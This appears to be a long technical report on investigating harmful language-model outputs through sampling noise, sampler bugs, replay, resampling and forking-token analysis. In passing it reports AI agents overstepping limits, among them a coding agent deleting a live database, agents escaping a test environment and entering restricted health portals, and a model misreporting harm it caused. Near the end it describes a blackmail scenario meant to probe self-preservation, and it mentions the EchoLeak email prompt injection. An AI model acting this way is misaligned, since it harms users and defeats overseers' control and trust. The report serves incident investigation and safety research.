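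These tests covered mathematics, so they don't show how often rounding turns a refusal into a harmful reply. Under greedy decoding, it never would in the running example, because the gap of 6 between "Sorry" and "Sure" is far too wide for rounding to reverse. But if another request left the two tokens almost tied, the model could refuse on one run and comply on the next. A prompt's harm probability can therefore lie between 0 and 1 even at temperature zero.

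When the sampler does make a random draw, rounding moves the boundary between tokens. In BF16, the nearest values to a score of 6 are about 5.97 and 6.03. If the score of "Sorry" rises to 6.03, the boundary moves from 0.99753 to 0.99760, and a noise number of 0.99755 gives "Sorry" instead of "Sure". Out of a million requests, about 76 have noise numbers between those two boundaries, compared with 2,473 that get harmful replies. The noise number in the running example, 0.9990, is above both boundaries, so it gives "Sure" either way. A long reply is more likely to be affected, because rounding can change the result of each draw.

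### What services and software offer

A seed fixes the sampler noise, but the scores can still vary. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to give the same result for the same seed and settings. Its replies carry a fingerprint, a code that changes when the company alters the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, outputs will "mostly be identical". But Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, describes some variation as "not uncommon" even then.

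OpenAI may be phasing out the seed parameter. *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, reports that the setting is marked as deprecated in the older Chat Completions interface. Another thread, *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API*, reports that the newer Responses interface doesn't accept a seed. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* recommends the newer interface for new projects.

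People who run open models themselves have more control. vLLM is a widely used program for serving models. An older version of *Reproducibility*, a part of its manual, warned that its online server could not reproduce outputs because the timing of requests was unpredictable. With batch-invariant kernels, that timing no longer affects the arithmetic. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes an optional mode that uses these kernels and gives the same reply for the same seed at temperatures above zero. The mode is still in beta and works only on certain chips. SGLang, a rival program, has a similar mode, which its *Deterministic Inference* page lists as off by default.

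In SGLang's deterministic mode, every request uses a seed of 42 unless the user supplies another. In the running example, if a million people send the harmful request and nobody changes the seed, they all get the same reply, so there will be either no harmful replies or a million, instead of about 2,473.

These modes are optional mainly because they are slower. On one GPU, Thinking Machines Lab's test server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the lab's first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. According to *LLM-42* (2026), one user who asks for determinism on a shared server slows down everybody in the batch, and in its test a single such request cut the server's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests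 that this may be why companies mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

Newer methods make inference deterministic with less overhead. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast kernels and pads batches with filler so that the kernels always receive a batch of the same shape. *EigenAI* (2026) claims that its deterministic system adds only about 1.8% to the response time, but the developers measured this themselves, on one family of GPUs.

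Batch-invariant kernels also don't guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses this with a system that restricts the arithmetic to operations that round identically on every chip it supports. A server can also change what the kernels receive by splitting a long prompt into pieces, reusing stored results from an earlier request, or checking several guessed tokens at once, as *Vosti* (2026) explains. An investigator who reruns a harmful request with the same seed but a different setup may therefore get a refusal, which would not show that the original report was false.

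### Strangers in the causal history

When many users share one random-number generator, another user's request can change which noise number comes next. Giving each user a separate seed prevents this, but other users' requests can still affect the output by changing the batch size, which can slightly change the token scores. Suppose the noise number is 0.99755 and the score of "Sorry" is 6 in a small batch and 6.03 in a large one. A harmful request arrives when the server is quiet, so the batch is small and the model complies. If enough other users had sent unrelated requests at that moment, the batch would have been large and the model would have refused, so by the but-for test, the absence of those requests is a cause of the harm.

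Traffic usually makes no such difference. With the same two scores, it would determine the first token in only about 3% of harmful replies, and it is not a cause when the number is 0.9990. There is also little reason to blame the strangers' requests, because nobody sending a recipe request could foresee the effect, and rounding has no known tendency to favour harmful tokens over harmless ones. A developer who wants fewer harmful replies would gain almost nothing by controlling the traffic and much more by widening the gap between the scores for "Sorry" and "Sure".

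A same-noise counterfactual assumes that the model would compute the same scores from the same text, but rounding errors in those scores can vary with the batch. If a small rounding error would reverse the result, an investigator who can't reconstruct the batch should say only that the model might have refused.

### Two failures in choosing tokens

Rounding errors like these occur even when software works as intended. Software bugs at a large company have also twice disrupted the choice of tokens itself.

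On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to answer ordinary questions with nonsense. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a change meant to improve the product had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The model chose "slightly wrong numbers", which produced meaningless strings of words, because kernels gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. OpenAI declared the service normal about seven and a half hours after identifying the problem. Its account doesn't make clear whether the kernels computed wrong probabilities or picked wrong tokens from correct ones.

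Anthropic took weeks to find the faults that occurred in its systems in August and September 2025, one of which affected token probabilities. On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, chips designed by Google. An optimization on those servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared. For example, a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Claude Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

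The other was the dropped-token fault from the first part of this report, which began with a rounding mismatch. Anthropic's models computed probabilities in BF16, but the software that prepares programs for the TPU converted some steps to FP32. Two steps that should have identified the same token as most likely could then identify different ones, and the most likely token was dropped from the list of candidates. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the sampler found the top-k tokens with an approximate method. It was supposed to be inaccurate only about the least likely candidates, but for certain batch sizes it returned completely wrong results.

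In a system with this second bug, other users' requests could bring the batch to one of the bad sizes. If the sampler then dropped "Sorry", the harm probability in the running example would rise from 0.00247 to 1.

### Why the faults looked like chance

Users of language models expect the same question to get different answers, some better than others, so a bug that spoils an occasional reply looks much like normal variation. Anthropic found early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. With the top-k bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

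A third, unrelated fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, 0.8% of them at first and 16% in the worst hour. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

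Suppose the sampler in the running example drops "Sorry" on one harmful request in a hundred and otherwise works correctly. The harm probability rises from 0.00247 to 0.01245, and the fault causes about four in five of the harmful replies, so someone who attributes one of them to chance will usually be wrong. A single reply isn't enough to identify the fault, because it begins with "Sure", a token that a correct sampler would also pick occasionally.

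### A test for a faulty sampler

Over many requests, the fault shows up as too many unlikely tokens. Suppose a service logs the probabilities that the model computed at each step. An investigator can choose a threshold, such as 1%, and count how often the sampler picked a token less likely than that. The expected count is

$$\text{expected count} = \sum_t m_t,$$

where $m_t$ is the total probability at step $t$ of all the tokens below the threshold. The sum works even though the tokens in a reply depend on each other, because the model computes each set of probabilities from the text so far. If the sampler works correctly, the actual count should differ from the expected one only by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the expected count or less.

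In 100,000 harmful requests to the model in the running example, the expected number of replies that open with "Sure" is 247, and 95% of the time the actual number will be within about 31 of that. The fault that drops "Sorry" once in a hundred requests would raise the number to about 1,245, which is more than chance could plausibly explain.

If the service samples with a top-p or top-k cutoff, the investigator's calculation must apply the same cutoff, or it will assign probability to tokens that the sampler correctly excluded. The log must also contain the probabilities from before the cutoff. If it were made after the sampler had dropped "Sorry", it would show a probability of 1 for "Sure", and the investigator could not detect the fault.

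For the same reason, the test can't detect corrupted probabilities. If Anthropic's misconfigured servers wrongly gave a Thai word a probability of 40%, a correct sampler would pick it about 40% of the time. The count would match the logged probabilities because both came from the same wrong numbers. To find such a fault, someone has to recompute the probabilities with a trusted implementation of the model.

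Recomputing the probabilities is faster than generating the reply, since the model can process the whole text and return the probabilities at every position in a single pass. Repeating the count with these probabilities exposes both kinds of fault, because the Thai word now has its correct, tiny probability.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) developed a more sensitive version for when the seed is known and the sampler uses Gumbel noise. At each position, a trusted copy of the model regenerates the noise, finds the token with the highest total of score and noise, and measures how far the total for the service's token falls below it. The gap is zero when the two tokens match, as over 98% did in the experiments. Rounding usually produces small gaps because it reverses only near-ties, but a dropped token can produce a large one. For example, if "Sorry" has a total of 6.5 and "Sure"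 has 0.8, but the service produces "Sure", the gap is 5.7, which is too large for a score error of 0.03 to explain.

To test the method, Karvonen and colleagues built two versions of a buggy sampler. For 1% of tokens, one version picked from the model's top 2 candidates with equal probability, and the other did the same with the top 32. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap revealed both versions within modest amounts of text. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed the top-2 version when the trusted results came from several types of GPU, because the normal differences between GPUs hid the bug. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps solved the problem. So did producing the trusted results on the same hardware as the service, in which case a few thousand tokens were enough.

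When the seed is unknown, Karvonen and colleagues recommend measuring how improbable the service's tokens are, on average, under the trusted probabilities. This test can catch major sampling bugs, but for some faults it needs five to ten times as much text. A dishonest company could also defeat the test by adjusting the temperature until the average looked right.

Both methods require the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them to check Claude or ChatGPT. They also work only if the trusted copy doesn't have the same fault. Anthropic's top-k code worked correctly on ordinary processors, so comparing its TPU results with results from those processors could have exposed the bug, while rerunning the code on the same TPUs might have repeated it. Correct implementations can also disagree. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that two standard programs differed about as much as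 if one had stored some intermediate results at lower precision, so someone has to decide how much disagreement counts as a fault.

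## Replaying and resampling a harmful episode in an incident review

A company that learns of a harmful reply often resends the same request. How to interpret the result depends on what the company kept the same and how many times it reran the request. The table lists three kinds of rerun for the harmful reply in the running example, which came from a noise number of 0.9990 at temperature 1.

| Rerun | What changes | Question it answers | Result in the running example |
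|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing | Is the record complete and authentic? | "Sure" every time |
| Resampling with nothing changed | Only the noise | How often does this situation end in harm? | "Sure" about once in 404 runs |
| Resampling after one change | The noise and one other factor, such as the temperature | Does that factor alter the rate? | "Sure" about once in 5,280 runs at temperature 0.7 |

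*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software for resampling the decisions of AI agents. In these programs, a language model chooses tools, such as a browser or a payment system, and acts on the results. The investigator first resamples one decision with the same model and context to get a baseline for how often harm occurs. The investigator can then force a different action, replace a tool's answer, edit the conversation or swap the model, and rerun the agent from that point to see whether harm becomes rarer.

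### When the harm does not happen again

Failing to reproduce a harmful output is weak evidence against the user's report. In the running example, a single rerun ends in a refusal 99.75% of the time, so an investigator should expect a refusal even if the report is true. A hundred reruns would all end in refusals 78% of the time.

Clean reruns don't rule out a defect either. Suppose the sampler also has the fault described earlier, which drops "Sorry" on one request in a hundred. Harm is then five times as likely, but there is still a 29% chance that a hundred reruns would all be clean. If the fault appears only at certain batch sizes, a test server with little traffic might never reproduce it.

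*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) compares agent failures to flaky software tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next although the code is the same. Rerunning a flaky test until it passes leaves the fault in place, so some debugging tools record a whole execution, including every outside input, and reproduce it exactly. The comparison is imperfect because fixing the cause of a flaky test should make it pass every time, whereas a sampler is supposed to vary, and a good fix to a model may only make harm rarer.

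Clean reruns of an incident can mislead. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, as Replit's chief executive confirmed. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the situation offline and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna in it 60 times without losing any data. Those runs were no evidence against the report, because in their main tests of five current models, about half of the sessions ended with the live records gone.

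### What a replay can prove

In software for recording agents, "replay" often has a weaker meaning than in this report. Chawla and Koul's Chronicle saves the input and output each time an agent calls the model or a tool, or decides where to go next. In a full replay, it returns the saved outputs without running the model. The recorder in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) similarly saves together the agent's exchanges with models and tools, their order, and the settings needed to restart the agent.

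An investigator can step through the episode by playing back saved outputs, but this can't show that the model wrote them, because a forged reply would play back just as well. Testing authenticity requires recomputing the reply from the stored noise. If the recorded noise number is 0.9990 and the recomputation produces "Sorry", the number is too far above the boundary for rounding to be a plausible explanation. The record may omit part of the prompt or list the wrong model version, the original sampler may have been faulty, or the reply may be fake. A match across hundreds of tokens is strong evidence that the record is right.

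Even a perfect match doesn't show that the reply came up in ordinary use. Someone who wanted an embarrassing example could try seeds until one produced "Sure", which would take about 404 attempts on average. It therefore helps to know when the record was made and whether anyone has changed it since.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that can seal each run with a digital signature, a timestamp and an entry in an append-only log. The report notes that a signature proves only that the signer had a certain key, and that anyone can set up a timestamp service and sign any date. The software therefore reports separately whether a record is intact and whether a trusted authority vouches for its date. Sealing a run also doesn't show whether there were earlier attempts that nobody recorded.

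Exact recomputation is often impossible on a shared service because of the batch effects described earlier. Shah's software reports how often the replayed agent takes the same action. He observes that a local model does replay exactly if it uses a fixed seed and handles one request at a time.

### Changing one thing

Replaying recorded outputs is most useful for testing fixes to the software around a model. In one of Chronicle's six test incidents, a user asked for a trade of about $1,000, and the agent sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. Chawla and Koul replay the agent's recorded decision to sell with a new version of the trading tool that blocks orders above a limit. The new tool would have stopped the order, and this result doesn't depend on assumptions about the sampling noise, because the model has already made its harmful choice by the time the order reaches the tool.

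They also tested whether this method would detect a badly written repair by making 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Of these, 82 altered the tools' behaviour on the recorded input, and the tests caught 51 of them. The other 31 changed only details such as a status label and still blocked the harmful action. Tests that also played back the tool's old response caught none, since the new code never ran. But the model outputs in all six incidents were simulated, and a successful test shows only that the repair stops this order, not how often the model misreads an amount.

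To find out whether a change makes the model itself behave differently, an investigator has to resample both versions, which takes many runs when the harm is rare. In the running example, 1,000 runs at temperature 1 and 1,000 at 0.7 would produce about 2.5 and 0.2 harmful replies on average, too few for a reliable comparison. An investigator who has the token probabilities can instead calculate how a temperature change affects the first token without rerunning the model. For a reworded prompt, one pass through the model gives the new probabilities. Longer replies usually still need resampling because many continuations can be harmful.

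Any edit to a prompt can shift the output probabilities, so the comparison should include an edit that ought not to matter. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested how stored facts about a user affect which sources models cite about the 2026 US midterm elections. When a memory said that the user distrusted mainstream media, the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited an article with false or conspiratorial claims rose from 24% to 54%. A memory about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect on average across the six models. Every trial of a question used the same search results, so changes on the web could not explain the increase.

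### What to record

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose that incident reports include the exact model and system version and, where not sensitive, settings such as temperature and random seed. Developers would also keep more detailed records of every input and output, changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, and would share these with investigators on request. Serious cases might also justify giving investigators secure access to the model.

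EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let a malicious email extract private data. Public notices describe the flaw but not the logs that would show why the agent obeyed the email.

To replay an episode, reviewers need everything the model received, including the user's message, the developer's instructions, descriptions of the model's tools and text added by the surrounding software. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that reconstructing exactly what an agent saw can be difficult because different parties supply these pieces. They also recommend logging the material and instructions given to whatever grades the result. If a language model classifies runs as harmful or harmless, its own random draws can change the count, as Larsen found. Hagar's software saves the complete request, the model name requested and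 the name the provider reports, because one name may refer to different models over time.

Investigating the sampler requires some additions to these lists. The table combines the lists with those additions and shows what investigators can still do when a record is missing.

| Record | Why it matters | What an investigator can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | Every rerun starts from it | Rebuild a likely context and report results for that reconstruction |
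| Model version | Ties the rate to the model that caused the harm | Show that some other model can cause the same harm |
| Temperature, top-p and top-k | Decide which tokens are possible and how likely they are | Give a rate for each plausible setting |
| Generator state at each step | Allows exact replay and same-noise counterfactuals | Estimate rates, or infer noise that fits the text |
| Token probabilities before any cutoff | Show how unlikely the reply was and help reveal sampler faults | Recompute them from the weights, or estimate the harm probability by resampling |
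| Batch size, software and chip type | Affect near-ties and can trigger faults | Say only that a near-tie might have gone the other way |
| Tool responses and state | Let an agent's episode unfold as before | Simulate the tools |

A missing seed matters least, because resampling needs only new random draws. In the running example, an investigator without the seed could still conclude that a temperature of 0.7 would have prevented the harmful reply with at least 92% probability. A missing model version is more serious, because a low rate of harmful replies in the current model might mean either that the original reply was a rare accident or that the developer has since fixed the problem.

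Official requirements have been less specific about records. According to Ezell and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires companies whose AI systems pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents. The third draft of the accompanying code of practice, from 2025, called for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a root cause analysis. When they wrote, the EU had not explained how to carry out that analysis or what information to use.

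### Records and systems that are out of reach

Companies limit how long they keep conversations to protect privacy. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company normally stores nothing. If a user reports a harmful reply two months later, there may therefore be no log of it. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a set period, with a longer period when agents handle money or other risky tasks and an extension when an investigation begins.

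Removing private details makes a log safer to share but less useful for reruns, since the model receives a different text. In Chatzi and colleagues' experiment, changing a fictional captain's name was enough to change the ending of a story. Outsiders can read or play back a redacted log, but an exact replay of the model's run may require the original. Automatic redaction can also miss private details. Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists passwords and personal data in general among the things NovaFabric's scanner can miss.

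Nobody can resample a retired model if the developer has kept neither its weights nor software that can run them. Tests on its successor may provide little evidence about the original.

For agents, the outside world is often the hardest thing to restore. An investigator can't resend a payment to see what happens, and a website may have changed since the incident. Recorded tool responses help only while the agent makes the same requests. If a new sample leads it to search for something else, the record contains no matching response. Chronicle stops with an error if the agent makes more or fewer calls than the record contains, and Chawla and Koul advise running destructive tools only in an isolated copy of the system. Shah excludes real tools with side effects. Resampling an agent therefore usually requires a simulated environment.

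### Rebuilding incidents from public reports

Wang and colleagues built such environments without access to the companies' logs. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to find incident reports, check them and build simulations. It collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Checks against more detailed sources led to corrections in 76 records and contradicted two. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

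The method treats each report as a claim that some hazard makes harm more likely. In the Replit case, the hazard is a set of software tests that uses the live database. ROGUE-AI builds one version of the situation with the hazard and a matched control in which the tests use a temporary database. After each run, ordinary code checks the files and records for damage, because the agent's account would be unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

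Wang and colleagues produced 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models three times in each condition. Depending on the model, 18 to 33% of sessions with the hazard ended in harm, compared with at most 1% of control sessions.

The rate of harm in the incident versions is more informative about the models than the low rate in the controls, because the method is meant to make the harm impossible in the controls. Before testing a model, ROGUE-AI runs a deliberately reckless script, which must cause harm in the incident version and none in the control. An agent that runs the Replit tests takes the same action in both versions, but only the incident version has live data to lose. The controls do show that the task doesn't lead to the same harm by another route.

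Wang and colleagues report that 89% of 108 replications succeeded, but they count a replication as successful if even one session with the hazard ended in harm. The five current models reproduced the harm in 57 of these in the main runs. Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23, and 16 more replications succeeded in later rounds, many after changes such as extra turns or missing product details. The 89% is therefore the share of replications in which at least one model could be led to the reported harm, not the rate at which current models cause it.

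Twelve replications never succeeded. For seven of them, the reports described the destructive command but little of what led up to it. Wang and colleagues accept that a failed replication doesn't show that the original report is false.

GPT-5.6-luna was run at least 30 times on each of 15 replications. Four ended in harm every time, five never did, and six had mixed results. In most of these situations, therefore, the random draw made no difference to whether harm occurred.

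Another test supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, stopped each one at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again with the context unchanged. They classed only 14 as rare slips, in which the harm recurred in fewer than three of five attempts and in none of three more. This doesn't establish that bad luck explains few incidents, because three runs per model mostly pick out harm that happens often. If all five models had the harm probability of the running example, the chance of seeing any harm in their 15 runs would be only 3.6%. The experiment therefore can't show how common such accidents are among millions of real requests.

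Wang and colleagues also reran part of a well-known 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. The evaluation organisation METR had investigated it by reading the agents' messages and transcripts, and Gensee had reproduced part of the escape from the test environment with a live agent. ROGUE-AI tested an earlier step, when agents given impossible tasks began asking one another for help.

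In one simulation, 35 of 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 posted requests for their key. When it listed a read-only copy of a site instead, none of the 70 agents posted. Because the agents read one another's posts, one early random draw may have influenced the others, which could not happen with 35 separate requests. A second run could therefore give a very different number.

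### One incident from report to finding

In September 2026, Australia's government began investigating how an OpenAI agent got into official health portals, including one that holds Medicare statistics. An outsider without the agent's logs can't replay the episode, but can build a similar portal and count how often an agent oversteps. In Wang and colleagues' version, an agent causes harm if it uses the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area that its task doesn't cover.

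GPT-5.6-luna did this in two of its first three runs. With so few runs, the observed share is a poor estimate of the harm probability, so the result needs an interval. The Wilson interval, which both Shah and Wang and colleagues use, is suitable even when no run ends in harm. For $k$ harmful runs out of $n$, its limits are

$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}},$$

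where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Two harmful runs out of three give an interval of 21 to 94%, which is too wide to be much use. In 30 further runs, GPT-5.6-luna entered the restricted area 21 times, which narrows the interval to 52 to 83%. It never did so in 60 control runs, for which the interval is 0 to 6%.

An investigator could report that, in an offline reconstruction, GPT-5.6-luna entered the restricted area in 21 of 30 runs (70%, 95% interval 52 to 83%) and in none of 60 control runs (95% interval 0 to 6%). An unlikely random sample is therefore a poor explanation for this behaviour in this model and situation. The five models together entered the area in 14 of their 15 main runs, so the behaviour was not specific to one model.

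The interval accounts for chance in the sampling but not for errors in the reconstruction, which may matter more. To check their method, Wang and colleagues had another model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions for the rebuilt versions and 11 of 33 for the first versions, but the two agreed on whether an incident recurred in only six of 11 cases. If OpenAI kept the full context and the original model, it could avoid much of this uncertainty by resampling the actual episode.

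## Finding the draw at which an output turned harmful

Resampling a whole episode shows how often a situation ends in harm. An investigator can also resample from points inside the reply to find where harm became likely. In the running example, the first token determines the outcome, but a longer reply contains hundreds of draws. Several of them may pass the but-for test, and some usually affect the outcome much more than others.

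### Harm probability along a text

The harm probability given the text so far is the chance that a reply will end in harm if the model continues from that point with fresh random draws. To estimate it, an investigator keeps the text up to that point, has the model finish it about 100 times, and counts the harmful endings. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a safety system that uses the same probability and can stop a reply early if the estimate is high.

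The estimate concerns what is likely to follow, which can differ from what the text already contains. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) gives the example "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no dangerous information yet, although its likely continuations do. But it would be a mistake to mark every earlier part of a harmful reply as unsafe, because that would make openings such as "I" and "The" look dangerous.

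*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) pictures all the replies a model could give as a tree. Each branch is a token, each complete reply is a leaf, and the harm probability is the total probability of the harmful leaves. At any fork, it is therefore the average of the harm probabilities along the branches, weighted by how likely the sampler is to take each one:

$$h(\text{text}) = \sum_w p(w)\, h(\text{text} + w)$$

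Here $h$ is the harm probability and $w$ runs over the possible next tokens. In the running example, the average is $0.99753 \times 0 + 0.00247 \times 1 = 0.00247$.

A particular draw can raise or lower the harm probability, but the next step leaves it unchanged on average over all the draws the model could make. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, because each bet changes it but the expected amount after the next bet equals the current amount. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use martingales to study text generation in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, although they track a model's accumulated prediction errors instead of harm. They point out that replies have a maximum length, so by a standard theorem the average also stays the same when replies stop at different points.

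The harm probability before a draw is the average of its possible values after the draw, weighted by each token's probability, so it has no upward drift. If a reply starts at 0.001 and ends in harm, at 1, the changes at the individual draws add up to 0.999, and every increase came from a draw that turned out worse than average. A token with probability $p$ can multiply the harm probability by at most $1/p$, because $p$ times the new value is one of the terms in the average. A token with a 50% chance of being picked can at most double the harm probability, and a token that is certain to be picked can't change it.

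Investigators mostly look at replies that ended in harm, and in replies selected this way, the probability of harm rises or stays the same on average from one step to the next. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* that the probability of success follows the same pattern in runs that end with the right answer to a problem. The pattern would also appear among the winners in a game of pure chance, although they interpret it as the model accumulating evidence. A rising probability of harm in an incident transcript is therefore no evidence that the model was working towards harm. Individual runs are much less smooth than the average. In the six models tested on competition mathematics, the probability of success rose steadily in only 15 to 45% of the correct runs.

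### Difference and ratio

Suppose another harmful request has a harm probability of 0.001, and the harmful reply requires three unlucky draws. The model must open with "Well", then draw "sure", and then "First", which begins the instructions. Any other token at any of these points leads to a harmless reply.

| Token drawn | Its probability | Harm probability before | Harm probability after | Difference | Ratio |
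|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Well" | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 4 |
| "sure" | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.396 | 100 |
| "First" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

The last draw, "First", caused the largest absolute increase in the probability of harm, from 0.4 to 1. The largest relative increase came from "sure", which made harm a hundred times as likely. The differences for all the draws add up to 0.999 and the ratios multiply to 1,000, so both measures account for the whole rise from 0.001 to 1, but they divide it differently among the draws.

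The difference is useful for measuring how much danger a draw added. If the harmful reply would do $1 million of damage, the first draw raised the expected damage by $3,000, the second by $396,000 and the third by $600,000.

The ratio is better for explaining why this reply went wrong when others that began the same way did not. After "Well", the word "sure" is a hundred times as common in replies that end in harm as in replies generally, so it is also a good warning sign. Out of a million replies, 250,000 open with "Well", 2,500 of those continue with "sure", and 1,000 of those go on to "First" and end in harm. A filter that stopped replies at "sure" would stop all the harmful ones and 1,500 harmless ones, compared with 249,000 harmless ones if it stopped them at "Well".

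Ratios are harder to estimate. If an investigator resamples 100 times from a point where the harm probability is 0.004, there is a 67% chance of seeing no harmful endings, which leaves nothing to divide by. Ratios also give a rise from one in a billion to one in ten million the same weight as the rise at "sure". Differences are easy to estimate for large changes but barely show early ones. An investigator can avoid choosing between the two by reporting the whole series.

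### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for "forking tokens", which strongly affect how a text ends. They took one answer from GPT-3.5 to each of 30 questions in seven tasks, ranging from coin-flip puzzles to story-writing. At each token, they had the model finish the answer 30 times from every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten alternatives. They then used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to check for abrupt changes in how often each answer appeared.

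The test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to a general-knowledge exam, 27% of answers to school mathematics problems and none of the answers to the coin-flip puzzles. Some changes happened at important words. In a question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common ending until the model wrote "Mia", after which nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Other changes happened in unlikely places, as in a mathematics problem where the final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

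Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a run would finish without drawing a token that greatly changed the likely outcome. The task averages ranged from 13% to 33%. Most of the risk built up over many tokens, each with only a small chance of redirecting the text. A developer who removes the fork found in one incident may therefore leave many others in place.

The method uses about a million tokens for each answer. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, describes a binary search that uses fewer. It repeatedly divides the text to find where the probability of success changes sharply, but it can miss a rise that a later fall cancels out. Another shortcut is to look for places where the model's probabilities were spread over several possible next tokens, but *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that this also picks out trivial choices, such as "company" or "company's".

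With so many tokens to check, some will seem important by chance. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, tried to allow for this. They gave 230 mathematics problems to seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and had each model finish its answer 64 times from every token. They called a token a cliff if the share of correct endings fell by more than

$$0.1 + 1.645 \times \text{SE},$$

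where SE is the standard error of the drop. They then checked the first cliff in each wrong answer with new continuations. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of school problems, 60% of the continuations that began just before the cliff were correct, compared with 23% of those that began just after it. A cliff wasn't always final, since 32% of the answers that contained one still ended correctly. In one answer the chance of success had fallen to 16%, then recovered to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself.

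Some of the cliffs can't be real. Depending on the model, 9 to 48% of them were tokens to which the model had given a probability above 99%. By the averaging rule, such a token can't lower the chance of success by more than one percentage point, but a token counted as a cliff only if the measured drop was at least 18 points. These drops must be due to noise or some mismatch between the continuations and the original run. Noise is plausible because, if the true chance of success is one half, noise alone will exceed the threshold at about three tokens in a thousand, and Ko and colleagues searched 1,610 answers. Anyone searching a long reply for the worst draw should expect similar false positives and confirm the result with fresh runs.

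None of these experiments involved harmful replies. The same methods apply, with harmful endings in place of wrong answers, but forks may be more or less common.

### Which sentences matter

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so researchers have also compared whole sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect run for each problem, averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations starting just after it and 100 starting just before it. To measure the sentence's contribution, they kept only those continuations from the second set in which the model replaced it with a sentence that had a different meaning.

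They compared the two sets of final answers using KL divergence, which averages the log ratios of the answers' probabilities. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation. In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first, which sharply raised its chance of reaching the right answer, 19. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, did not detect the importance of this sentence because the model had not yet done the calculation.

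*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to blackmail. In a well-known test scenario, an AI email assistant learns that a company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. The researchers collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence of the reasoning.

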